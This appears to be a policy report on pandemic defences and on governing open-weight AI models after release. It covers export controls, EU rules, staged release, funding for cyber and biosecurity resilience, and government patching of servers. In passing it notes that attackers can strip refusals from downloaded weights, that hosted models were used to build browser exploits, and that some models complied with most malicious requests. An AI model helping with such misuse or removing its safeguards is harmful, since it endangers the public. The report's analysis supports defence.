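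Far-ultraviolet light (wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres) kills viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes. Esvelt reports that each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) removes about 90% of the infectious pathogens. An American industrial-hygiene body set its exposure limit for skin at 478 mJ/cm² a day, which is about 1 mJ/cm² a minute over eight hours. A lamp at that limit would therefore remove about 90% of the virus floating in a room every minute or two.

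The same lamp does little at close range. A droplet that takes one second to travel between two people receives about 0.017 mJ/cm², which removes only 2 to 4% of the virus. A brighter lamp would help, but another body, which sets international guidelines, limited exposure to 23 mJ/cm² and declined to raise the limit until it saw more safety studies. Under that limit, cleaning the air takes about 20 times as long.

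The evidence in 2022 that far-UVC light is safe was encouraging but limited. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of regular exposure, but there were few studies of people. Strong lamps can also produce ozone, which is harmful to breathe. Researchers had shown that the light kills germs, but had not tested how much it reduces transmission between people. Esvelt suggested fitting lamps at all of a large employer's sites, switching them on at a randomly chosen half, and testing the staff for infections over a year. Such a trial would also show whether people who avoid infection at work are infected at home instead.

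### Vaccines and treatments within 100 days

In 2021, the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published.

Vaccine design caused little of the delay. According to Esvelt, scientists can design a vaccine based on genetic material within a day of getting the genome. Moderna gave its Covid-19 vaccine to the first volunteer after 65 days. Researchers could shorten this stage by developing prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses in advance, so that they only need to adapt one to the new virus.

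Clinical trials took most of the remaining time. Esvelt suggests combining the first two phases and vaccinating people around each known case. Because these people are at high risk of infection, a trial needs fewer of them to show whether the vaccine works. Regulators can also review results as they arrive. But a shorter trial is less likely to reveal rare side effects, so it may be wise to start with people in the greatest danger.

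A vaccine authorised on day 100 still has to reach people. If the world's factories could make a billion doses a month, they would need 16 months to make two doses for each of eight billion people. Companies can start production before the trials finish, though they may have to throw the doses away, and governments can keep factories ready between epidemics.

Politics can also slow vaccines down. In August 2025, the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines, such as Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus.

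Existing drugs can sometimes help sooner than a new vaccine. In Britain, a trial that began in March 2020 showed by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals can prepare by agreeing in advance on how to run such trials. Antiviral drugs that work against many viruses would also be useful, but a stockpiled drug might not work against the next virus.

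### One outbreak from first infection to vaccine

To combine these timings, suppose 100 people in a city of ten million are infected on day 0, R is 3, and the total number infected triples every five days. The city's sewage is as favourable for detection as Northern California's, and its laboratory reads a billion fragments a week. Protective measures start a week after the warning, and the first vaccine doses arrive 100 days after it.

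| Event | Results take 3 days | Results take 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Virus reaches the detection threshold | Day 28, 43,000 infected | Day 28, 43,000 infected |
| Warning | Day 31, about 80,000 infected | Day 42, about 900,000 infected |
| Protective measures begin | Day 38, about 390,000 infected | Day 49, over 3 million infected |
| First vaccine doses | Day 131 | Day 142 |

The faster laboratory gives its warning when less than a tenth as many people have been infected. The city would have to sequence ten times as many fragments to gain about the same 11 days. This is a good argument for SecureBio's decision to spend much of its grant on speed.

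Without protective measures, the outbreak would infect more than nine in ten people and end before any vaccine arrived. If measures that begin on day 38 cut R to 0.6, about 730,000 people would be infected in total. If they cut R only to 0.96, almost 1.9 million would be infected by the time the first vaccine arrived. Both figures allow for people who have become immune. The measures would have to last at least three months, and people may not keep them up that long.

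Esvelt makes the same objection to relying on vaccines. Omicron infected a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half of those in Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced. A virus released at several airports at once would spread even faster. Contact tracing may not keep up either, since people with influenza often pass it on after about two and a half days. The best defense against a fast-spreading virus is protection already in place when the outbreak begins, such as clean air in schools and offices. A vaccine then protects the people these measures have kept from infection.

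### Stealthy pathogens and neglected stockpiles

A slow virus without early symptoms is dangerous because it might infect a large part of the population before doctors notice anything. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* (Kaufman, 2025) gives the example of a faster-spreading version of HIV. Sequencing has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling ill, and a slowly growing outbreak leaves more time to act on a warning.

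A stealthy virus might leave little trace in sewage or in the nose, so SecureBio wants to add blood samples to its monitoring. Such a virus would also be difficult to contain. People are unlikely to wear respirators for months against a disease that nobody seems to have, and air filters don't stop a virus that spreads through sex or blood. Early detection would have to lead to testing and, if possible, treatment.

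Governments stop paying for stockpiles when a crisis is over. The United States handed out about 85 million respirator masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. Reusable respirators that hospitals use and maintain all the time would be less likely to lose funding.

Esvelt hopes that cleaner air will pay for itself by preventing everyday illness. He cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. At 2022 prices, far-ultraviolet lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. If ten people work in that space, their illnesses cost about $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of their infections to break even. That seems unlikely, since people also catch diseases at home and on the bus. Unless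 the lamps have become much cheaper, employers have little reason to install them for ordinary colds and flu, and governments would have to pay for the protection the lamps offer in a pandemic.

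## What can still be controlled after release

Clean air, DNA screening and quick repairs protect people whichever model an attacker uses. Nobody can recall published weights, but governments and companies can still influence which models come out next, where people download and run models, and what happens to someone who uses one for a crime. Most of these controls hinder careless or unskilled people more than determined ones. Only the decision to publish the next model affects everybody, and in late 2026 the biggest changes to that decision came from China.

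### Six places to intervene

| Point of control | Who acts | What they can stop | Effect on a determined user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next release | The developer, or a government that requires a licence | Publication of a new model or of its most dangerous abilities | Has to use an older model, a rival's model or stolen weights |
| Download sites | Hugging Face and similar platforms | Easy access to a model | Gets a copy elsewhere |
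| Hosts of ready-made models | The hosting company | Suspicious requests and accounts | Changes host or runs the model privately |
| Rented computing | The cloud provider | Large rentals by customers it can't identify | Uses a false identity, buys machines or chooses a smaller model |
| Public procurement | Governments | Use by agencies and contractors | None |
| Law on harmful acts | Police and courts | Some attacks, through the threat of punishment | Risks prison if police can identify and reach them |

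A download site can refuse to list altered models that have lost their safeguards, which makes them harder for a beginner to find. Removal can't achieve much more for popular models, because people have built too many other models from them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a think-tank proposal, counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that people have built from Alibaba's Qwen, and a site that removed Qwen would have to deal with those as well.

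Hosting companies could do more to prevent misuse. They can see what their customers ask a model, but none blocked Epoch AI when it used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox. Hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks can offer the same open models, and competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing, which probably leaves little money for monitoring. Hosts could share lists of banned customers so that a ban by one applied at the others, though an honest security researcher who was listed might lose access everywhere.

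Companies that rent out servers know who pays and how many processors they use, but normally don't look at what a customer runs. Identity checks on large rentals would make it harder for a gang to run the largest models privately, but wouldn't stop it from running a smaller model on its own computers.

Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tools someone uses, so criminal law needs no special rule for open weights. The law may deter a local gang, but it is a much weaker deterrent to spies whose government protects them.

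### How far American export controls reach

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that these controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right "chokepoints". The law treats a model differently depending on whether its weights are private, available only through a service, or public.

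While the weights are private, a government can require a licence to send them abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring one for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly double what the most advanced models had used by then. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule exempted any model that its developer had "published". In American export law, technology is published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, which is true of most open-weight models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, but the law's general exemption for published technology predates the rule and still applies.

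This exemption is sensible because once copies of a file are on computers around the world, a licence requirement burdens honest researchers and hardly anyone else. Oddly, though, a company that might have needed a licence under the 2025 rule to send its weights to one firm in China could have avoided the requirement by giving them to everybody.

A government can also control access to a model that stays on the company's computers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel because the department had never before treated access to a model as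 an export. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions.

A single letter had cut off users all over the world. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines. Lawfare overstated the connection when it called this the market's reply, because Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, and the model was weaker than the two Anthropic had withdrawn. But anyone who downloaded it could keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decided.

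Congress could go further and require a licence before a developer publishes weights. This would regulate the most important decision, whether to publish at all, but only for developers subject to American law. It might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. A licence that covered only foreign users would achieve little, because an American could download the model and post it abroad.

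### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has mostly left open models alone. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. The report relied on three unnamed sources, and the White House had not yet published the framework.

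Such an exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can correct a closed model after release but can't correct the copies of an open one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the AI industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that they should still face requirements to reduce risk. The administration may have wanted to concentrate on the most capable models, which are closed. It could do that with a capability threshold, which would exclude most open models today but include any that caught up.

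Congress has paid more attention to Chinese models. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use them, including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to Yeni Şafak, the report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product, so that buyers can tell whether the product contains a Chinese model. None of these proposals was law when the chairmen published the report. They did not establish that any of the companies had suffered a cyberattack or lost sensitive information because it used a Chinese model.

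The administration has discussed a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Officials hope that publicity will discourage companies from using the models without a new ban that might anger industry or Beijing. One of the government's own websites used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

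American policy also favours domestic open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairmen want a national programme to speed up the development of American open models.

### Misuse and dependence

Most of these American proposals address the worry that companies will build on cheap Chinese models and then depend on Chinese suppliers. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares the Chinese strategy, in which free weights draw customers to the paid services around them, to Huawei's in telecommunications. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats this dependence as a more plausible case against open weights than the claim that they will destroy investment in better models. Part of the dispute is also about trade, and Treasury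 Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies found to have copied American models by distillation.

A Chinese model may also create risks for the company that uses it. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CrowdStrike test in which DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject, such as Tibet. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through American hosts, which keeps customer data from the developer but doesn't remove faults in the weights. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden weakness.

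None of this concerns misuse by someone who chose the model to attack others. If Airbnb replaced Qwen with an American model, a criminal could still download Qwen. In 2025, an evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. That difference matters to a company whose chatbot deals with the public, but much less to an attacker who has the weights of either kind of model and can remove its refusals.

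Policies against dependence can make misuse easier. If a government pays for strong American open models, attackers get them as well as companies, so the government needs to know what the models can do before they are released. A few of the House recommendations would help against attackers whatever models they use. These include coordinated reporting of AI-related incidents through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and an independent board to investigate serious incidents.

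### China's draft export rules

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so China's rules could do more than America's to change what attackers can download. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft distinguishes several cases, according to the commerce ministry's answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) and the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

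| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it passes set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Export ban |
| AI-assisted searches for software flaws, if they pass set thresholds | Licence |
| Weights and other core technology of the largest or leading models | Licence, granted automatically for open-source release |
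| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |
| Use over the internet of a large model that needs a licence | Not covered |

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model counts as large or leading if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, while four had passed the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The ranking test is very broad because rankings disagree and a model could qualify on a single measure, such as how much people use it. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important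 data". *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, instead treats such data as a separate reason for control, as Akin does for more sensitive "core data".

Despite these low thresholds, the draft would not end open releases. The ministry says exports with an automatic licence could go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. For most open models, the new duty would therefore amount to paperwork, although it would give the government a chance to object. The export ban could matter more, because banned technologies cannot be licensed. But it is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model such as GLM-5.3, which can write both exploits and ordinary software. Akin notes that the scope of the controls is still unsettled.

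The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal on 3 December. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it to foreign users. According to IT之家, state media said within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published their models. In November, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the two-trillion threshold, so the temporary rule has not stopped large releases. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion for public technology may encourage companies to publish their biggest models before the final rules arrive.

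### What Alibaba and Tencent changed

Some Chinese companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their ability in biology, would become great enough to do real harm.

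Alibaba's decision gives stronger protection, because the company keeps all the controls of a closed model. Users can run Tencent's Hy4 privately and try to train the missing skills back in, as they can with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both decisions followed the government's proposal, which may have influenced them, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because this prevents other hosts from selling access to it at a lower price. Alibaba could therefore open a later model if doing so were more profitable.

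### What EU law can achieve after publication

The EU's AI Act applies whenever somebody makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, including by posting it on Hugging Face (De Gregorio, 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*). It exempts open-source models from many duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the Chinese draft. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so the strongest ones should fall under the EU's stricter duties even though they are open.

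Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Most of these duties help only before the weights are published. A developer that tests its model properly may find a reason to filter the training data again or keep the weights private. Protection against theft is no longer useful once anyone can download the model.

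A few duties remain useful after publication. The developer can collect reports of misuse from victims and researchers, although it has no logs of its own. The European Commission can also order it to withdraw a model, which would stop official downloads and put pressure on European hosts but would not remove private copies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives companies with European customers a reason to test carefully, but little incentive to a developer that has no business in Europe and only posts a file.

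De Gregorio would rather regulate specific dangerous abilities than computing power, because a computing-power threshold catches some inefficient but harmless models and misses efficient dangerous ones. The Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on what it can do. But the Commission can only do this in time if somebody tests the model before its developer publishes it.

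### Staged release, outside testing and safe harbours

In a staged release, defenders get a model first and the public gets the weights later, as with Z.ai's two-week pause before it released GLM-5.3. De Gregorio suggests a variation, which he admits is technically difficult, in which the developer publishes most of a model but requires identity checks for access to the components most useful for hacking. Governments could also require outside testing before publication, such as the full-access audits that the UK AI Security Institute favours.

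De Gregorio would offer a safe harbour, or protection from legal liability, to developers that test their models properly, describe them openly and release them responsibly. The Manhattan Institute would instead give American AI companies an exemption from competition law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

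The institute's plan depends on models that are good enough to beat Chinese rivals but safe enough to publish. The institute argues that such models exist, but only in a narrow range of capability. That range could disappear if Chinese open models became dangerous, because an American model would then have to be about as dangerous to compete. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve a release, so they need the power to delay a model without the developer losing its legal protection.

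Critics worry that such controls concentrate power. If officials must approve each release, they can favour particular companies or use access as a political weapon. After the June order against Anthropic, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States could cut off access overnight. Testing also costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one. These are good reasons to limit outside testing to the most capable models, publish the criteria, and give the tester a deadline, but they are weaker objections to testing itself, since a model that passes within a few weeks still becomes available to everyone.

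During a staged release, the developer usually chooses who may study the model, and may leave out its harshest critics. If an independent body could select some of the researchers instead, a short delay in releasing the weights would hinder research only a little. Permanently withholding the weights, however, would keep most outsiders from studying how the model works inside.

Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. A government can punish a company it has jurisdiction over, but not a foreign developer with no local business or someone who posts stolen weights anonymously. A liability safe harbour is similarly limited because it attracts only companies that fear lawsuits. Outside testing would still be worthwhile for the few companies able to train the strongest models, because those companies are large, well known and easy to find. Whether testing delays the spread of a dangerous ability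 depends on what developers in other countries publish.

### When one country's restriction buys time

Suppose developers in country A would publish a model with some dangerous ability at time t_A, and the first developer anywhere else would do so at t_B. If country A delays its own developers by d months, the world gains

$$G = \min(t_A + d,\ t_B) - \min(t_A,\ t_B)$$

months before anyone can download the ability. The table assumes a delay of 12 months.

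| Country A would publish in | Others would publish in | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Month 6 | Month 6 | none |
| Month 9 | Month 6 | none |

The United States is currently closest to the last row. If it stopped its companies from publishing weights, attackers and many honest users would use Chinese models, which are mostly stronger. On the wider contest over AI, Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time but doubts they can succeed when people around the world can release and adapt open models.

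A Chinese restriction could delay access for longer, but only until other countries' open models catch up. French and American companies also publish weights, and American support for domestic open models is meant to narrow the gap. If it succeeds, a future Chinese restriction will cause a shorter delay. Similarly, within China, Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen delays public access to an ability only if none of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai has already published a model that has it.

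By the same calculation, a shared rule could achieve more than several national ones. If the leading countries all required the same tests and the same pause before publication, t_A and t_B would both come later, and no company would lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests. China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries against the uncontrolled spread of AI technology. An agreement would be easiest to reach on models that could help someone start a pandemic, since no country could count on keeping the disease out.

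## Who pays for the defences and who runs them

Rules on publication can delay a dangerous model, but somebody still has to pay for software repairs, outbreak monitoring and clean air. PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites, yet the foundation that supports it left a weakness it had known about since 2024 unrepaired until October 2026. The foundation partly blamed a lack of resources. According to The Korea Times' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026), it called the delay a "structural failure" that also involved how its security team made decisions, so more money might not have been enough.

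### Why too few people pay for protection

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they pay and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A secure software library fits this description well. Suppose ten firms rely on a library that one volunteer maintains. Securing it would cost $100,000 a year and save each firm $30,000 a year in expected losses from break-ins.

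| Who pays | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $100,000 | −$70,000 | $30,000 |
| Nine firms | $11,111 | $18,889 | $30,000 |
| All ten firms | $10,000 | $20,000 | |

No firm will pay alone, although together they would gain $200,000 a year. Each firm does best if the other nine pay, so each has a reason to wait. Ten firms that know one another can solve this if each promises to pay $10,000 if the others do too, but the owners of millions of PHP websites can't easily make such a deal. The firms also have little reason to count losses that fall on their customers, so the library is probably worth more to society than to them.

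A developer that publishes a model doesn't bear all the harm either. Suppose each firm's expected loss was only $8,000 a year before a capable open-weight model was released, or $80,000 in total. Securing the library would have cost $100,000 a year, so it made sense to leave it alone. The release raises each firm's expected loss to $30,000. Even if the firms now cooperate perfectly, they spend $100,000 a year on security where they used to lose $80,000, and the developer pays none of the difference. But the developer doesn't collect most of the benefits of a free model either, so charging it for every harm could discourage releases that do more good than damage.

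Kapoor and Narayanan add a political explanation in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience requires lawmakers to find money and many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and voters may find it satisfying that the companies bear the cost.

### Six ways to correct the shortfall

| Approach | Example | Amount or legal effect |
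|---|---|---|
| Public spending | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 final | $8.5 million for the three best teams |
| Duties on software makers | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, with most duties due to start in December 2027 |
| Duties on infrastructure operators | EU's NIS2 Directive | Maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important operators |
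| Liability | Equifax's 2019 settlement with US authorities | At least $575 million |
| Insurance | Merck's claim after the NotPetya attack | $1.4 billion claimed, settled in 2024 |
| Contributions from AI developers | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations |

Public spending suits things that nobody owns, such as a volunteer's software library or a sewage-monitoring network. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, commissioned a security audit of PHP in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes two months of work by the security company Quarkslab, which focused on the most critical code because the budget was limited. Countries, like firms, can wait for one another to pay, because an audit funded by German taxpayers also benefits website owners everywhere else.

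Legal duties work better when a company already controls the system that needs protecting. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital components to fix flaws throughout a support period. They must also report flaws in open-source components to the maintainers and share any fix they write. In the ten-firm example, requiring each firm to secure its own copy could cost $1 million, compared with $100,000 if the firms shared a fix. The Act largely exempts unpaid volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing their software.

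OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposes that governments require AI developers, companies that host models (including open-weight ones), businesses that build on models, and users to secure the systems they control. This would spread the cost well beyond companies like OpenAI, though that isn't a reason to reject the proposal.

Liability makes a careless company pay for the harm it causes. Equifax, an American credit agency, failed to install a published fix in 2017, and thieves took data on about 147 million people. A large settlement gives other large companies a reason to patch, but a small clinic that couldn't afford security probably can't afford damages either. The EU's revised product liability rules, which countries had to adopt by December 2026, cover software but exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a manufacturer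 builds a volunteer's faulty library into its product, an injured customer can still sue the manufacturer. The rules compensate only individuals, so a hospital couldn't use them to recover the cost of an outage.

Insurance spreads losses, and an insurer can require two-factor authentication as a condition of cover. But insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. If each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, the expected total is $10 million a year. If the break-ins are independent, the insurer will rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. If a single flaw affects all the firms, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then $1 billion at once.

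Insurance may not cover the attacks that worry people most. Merck's insurers refused to pay for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack, arguing that it was an act of war, and Merck had to sue them. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London began requiring its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Governments may therefore end up covering the largest losses.

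AI developers can contribute tools and engineers that software maintainers couldn't otherwise afford. For example, engineers assigned to 19 projects under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme had merged dozens of patches by the time of the programme's first report. But the company chooses whom to help and can stop. A compulsory levy would be a steadier source of funding, but an American levy would fall mainly on developers of closed models and miss the Chinese developers of open ones.

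### Promises and money spent

The largest announced sum is the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation committed in October 2025 to health research and AI resilience together. It did not say how it would divide the money. It has awarded $17.2 million for sewage monitoring, which is less than 0.1% of the commitment. Usage credits such as Anthropic's are also hard to count as spending, because they cost the company less than their list price and a maintainer who has no time may never use them.

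Private donors also pay for some of the work. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, pledged $100 million for cybersecurity in 2024, partly to protect infrastructure. A grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund backed by large technology companies, created PHP's Ecosystem Security Team, according to *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026). When the PHP Foundation (2026) announced the team in May, the engineer who introduced it was taking time off from another job to do the work. A second engineer joined in September, a month before the emergency.

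The United States has cut some of its public capacity. CISA, its main civilian cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It also stopped funding a centre that had shared warnings with state and local governments, many of which can't afford their own security teams. The health department decided that year to wind down mRNA vaccine projects. The OpenAI Foundation's grant can't make up for these cuts, because it pays only for monitoring.

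### Who watches, warns and rehearses

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before release, and studies how to make them safer. It has reported funding of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It also evaluates foreign models for security risks. Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The two institutes can tell a government that a model has become better at hacking or biology, but they cannot block a release, order a hospital to install a fix or pay for the work.

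Cybersecurity agencies issue warnings about particular flaws, and health agencies watch for outbreaks. No public body in either country appears to be responsible for the steps in between, such as deciding that a test result gives water companies six months to prepare, telling them what to do and checking that they have done it.

A government could fill this gap with triggers agreed in advance. For hacking, they might look like this:

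| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A closed model completes a realistic intrusion in official tests | The cyber agency warns exposed sectors, and operators begin replacing equipment they can't patch |
| An open-weight model completes half the same steps | Hospitals and utilities test backups and rehearse manual operation |
| An open-weight model completes the intrusion | Shorter patching deadlines take effect, and emergency teams help operators that can't meet them |
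| Investigators confirm a serious attack of this kind | An independent board finds out which defences failed, and the government revises the triggers |

These thresholds are only illustrations. Settling them early helps because people disagree about ambiguous evidence when action is expensive, as they did over whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. A public benchmark would make a poor trigger because developers can train for it. Some triggers will go off too soon, which is a reason to start with measures that are useful regardless, such as testing backups.

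Once the US government confirms that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it gives its own agencies a deadline to patch it. But some were slow to install the PHP fix, according to IT Brew's *PHP raises questions on how (and when) to patch*. Agencies also need staff who know where PHP is running and time to test the update, which a deadline does not provide.

OpenAI says it led the coalition that prepared the response to the PHP emergency. Help Net Security reports that the process OpenAI has since proposed brings in governments at the third of five stages, after selected distributors and security companies have had a head start. This helps keep a flaw secret, but it means a company that sells both AI models and security tools may know about a national emergency before the agencies responsible for handling it.

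Governments rehearse some attacks. In the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, organised by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, participants built AI agents and worked alongside them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Hospitals and water companies need their own exercises, in which staff practise working without computers. The United States had a board for learning from serious incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The House chairmen's proposal for an independent investigation board would restore part of that function.

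### Repairing other people's servers

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the PHP repair was too slow and manual for the number of flaws to come. According to Mother Jones, he suggested that governments may need to monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps fix vulnerable servers themselves. OpenAI formally asked other experts the narrower question of whether governments or operators should use a flaw to regain administrative access to systems they own or are authorised to manage.

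The argument for the broader idea is that an unpatched server endangers people besides its owner, because attackers can use it to attack others or to steal data about its users. Many owners don't respond to warnings, and more than half of the servers originally exposed to the PHP flaws were still unpatched a month later. An automated repair could reach those servers in hours.

The nearest American precedent is from 2021, after hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind small programs that let them return. A federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of privately owned servers without first asking the owners, copy these programs as evidence and delete them. The FBI did not repair the underlying flaws. Its warrant depended on a crime already committed on those machines, so the case is weak support for changing a server that nobody has attacked. Japan changed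 its law in 2018 to let a government-backed institute try common passwords on people's internet-connected devices. When a password works, the institute leaves the device alone and has the internet provider warn the owner.

Repairing a server from outside is also technically risky. Teams that relied on external scans for the PHP flaws missed some vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged some safe ones, a Rapid7 researcher told ITPro. A reliable check might require exploiting the flaw, which could crash the website or expose private data in its memory. The update can then break other software that the government doesn't know about.

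Suppose a million servers are unpatched and an automatic repair disrupts 1% of them, or 10,000. If attackers would otherwise break into 0.1%, the repair prevents at most 1,000 break-ins, so it is worthwhile only if a break-in does more than ten times as much harm as a disruption. If attackers would otherwise break into 5%, the repair prevents up to 50,000 break-ins, and the case for it is much stronger. Few confirmed break-ins followed the PHP leak, so a mass repair in October might have done more harm than good, although officials could not have known this at the time.

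Privacy and accountability are harder to quantify. An agency that can enter any server to fix it can also read or copy the data there, and the owner may be unable to tell whether it did. Intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws for spying, so they should not decide which ones to fix. If a repair shuts down a clinic, the clinic needs to know who made the repair and how to claim compensation. A government also has no authority over most servers abroad.

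Hosting companies can do much of this with fewer of these problems. During the PHP emergency, customers who shared a server had to wait for their hosting company to update it. Requiring those companies to install updates by a deadline would protect many small websites without a government entering any of them. For abandoned servers, an internet provider could warn the owner and then cut off the connection if nobody replied. The government should enter servers only as a last resort, for flaws that criminals are already exploiting on a large scale. It should have to get a judge's approval, record every change and notify the owner promptly.

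### Small organisations and poorer countries

A criminal can use the same open-weight model against a bank or a village school, but the school can't afford the bank's defences. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that small utilities, schools and local governments need tested tools, instructions for using them and public support. Testing matters because a school can't judge a security company's claims. An open letter published by OpenAI asks security companies to give infrastructure operators hands-on help, and to measure progress by how many organisations are protected and whether the fixes work. These are better measures than the number of flaws found or credits offered.

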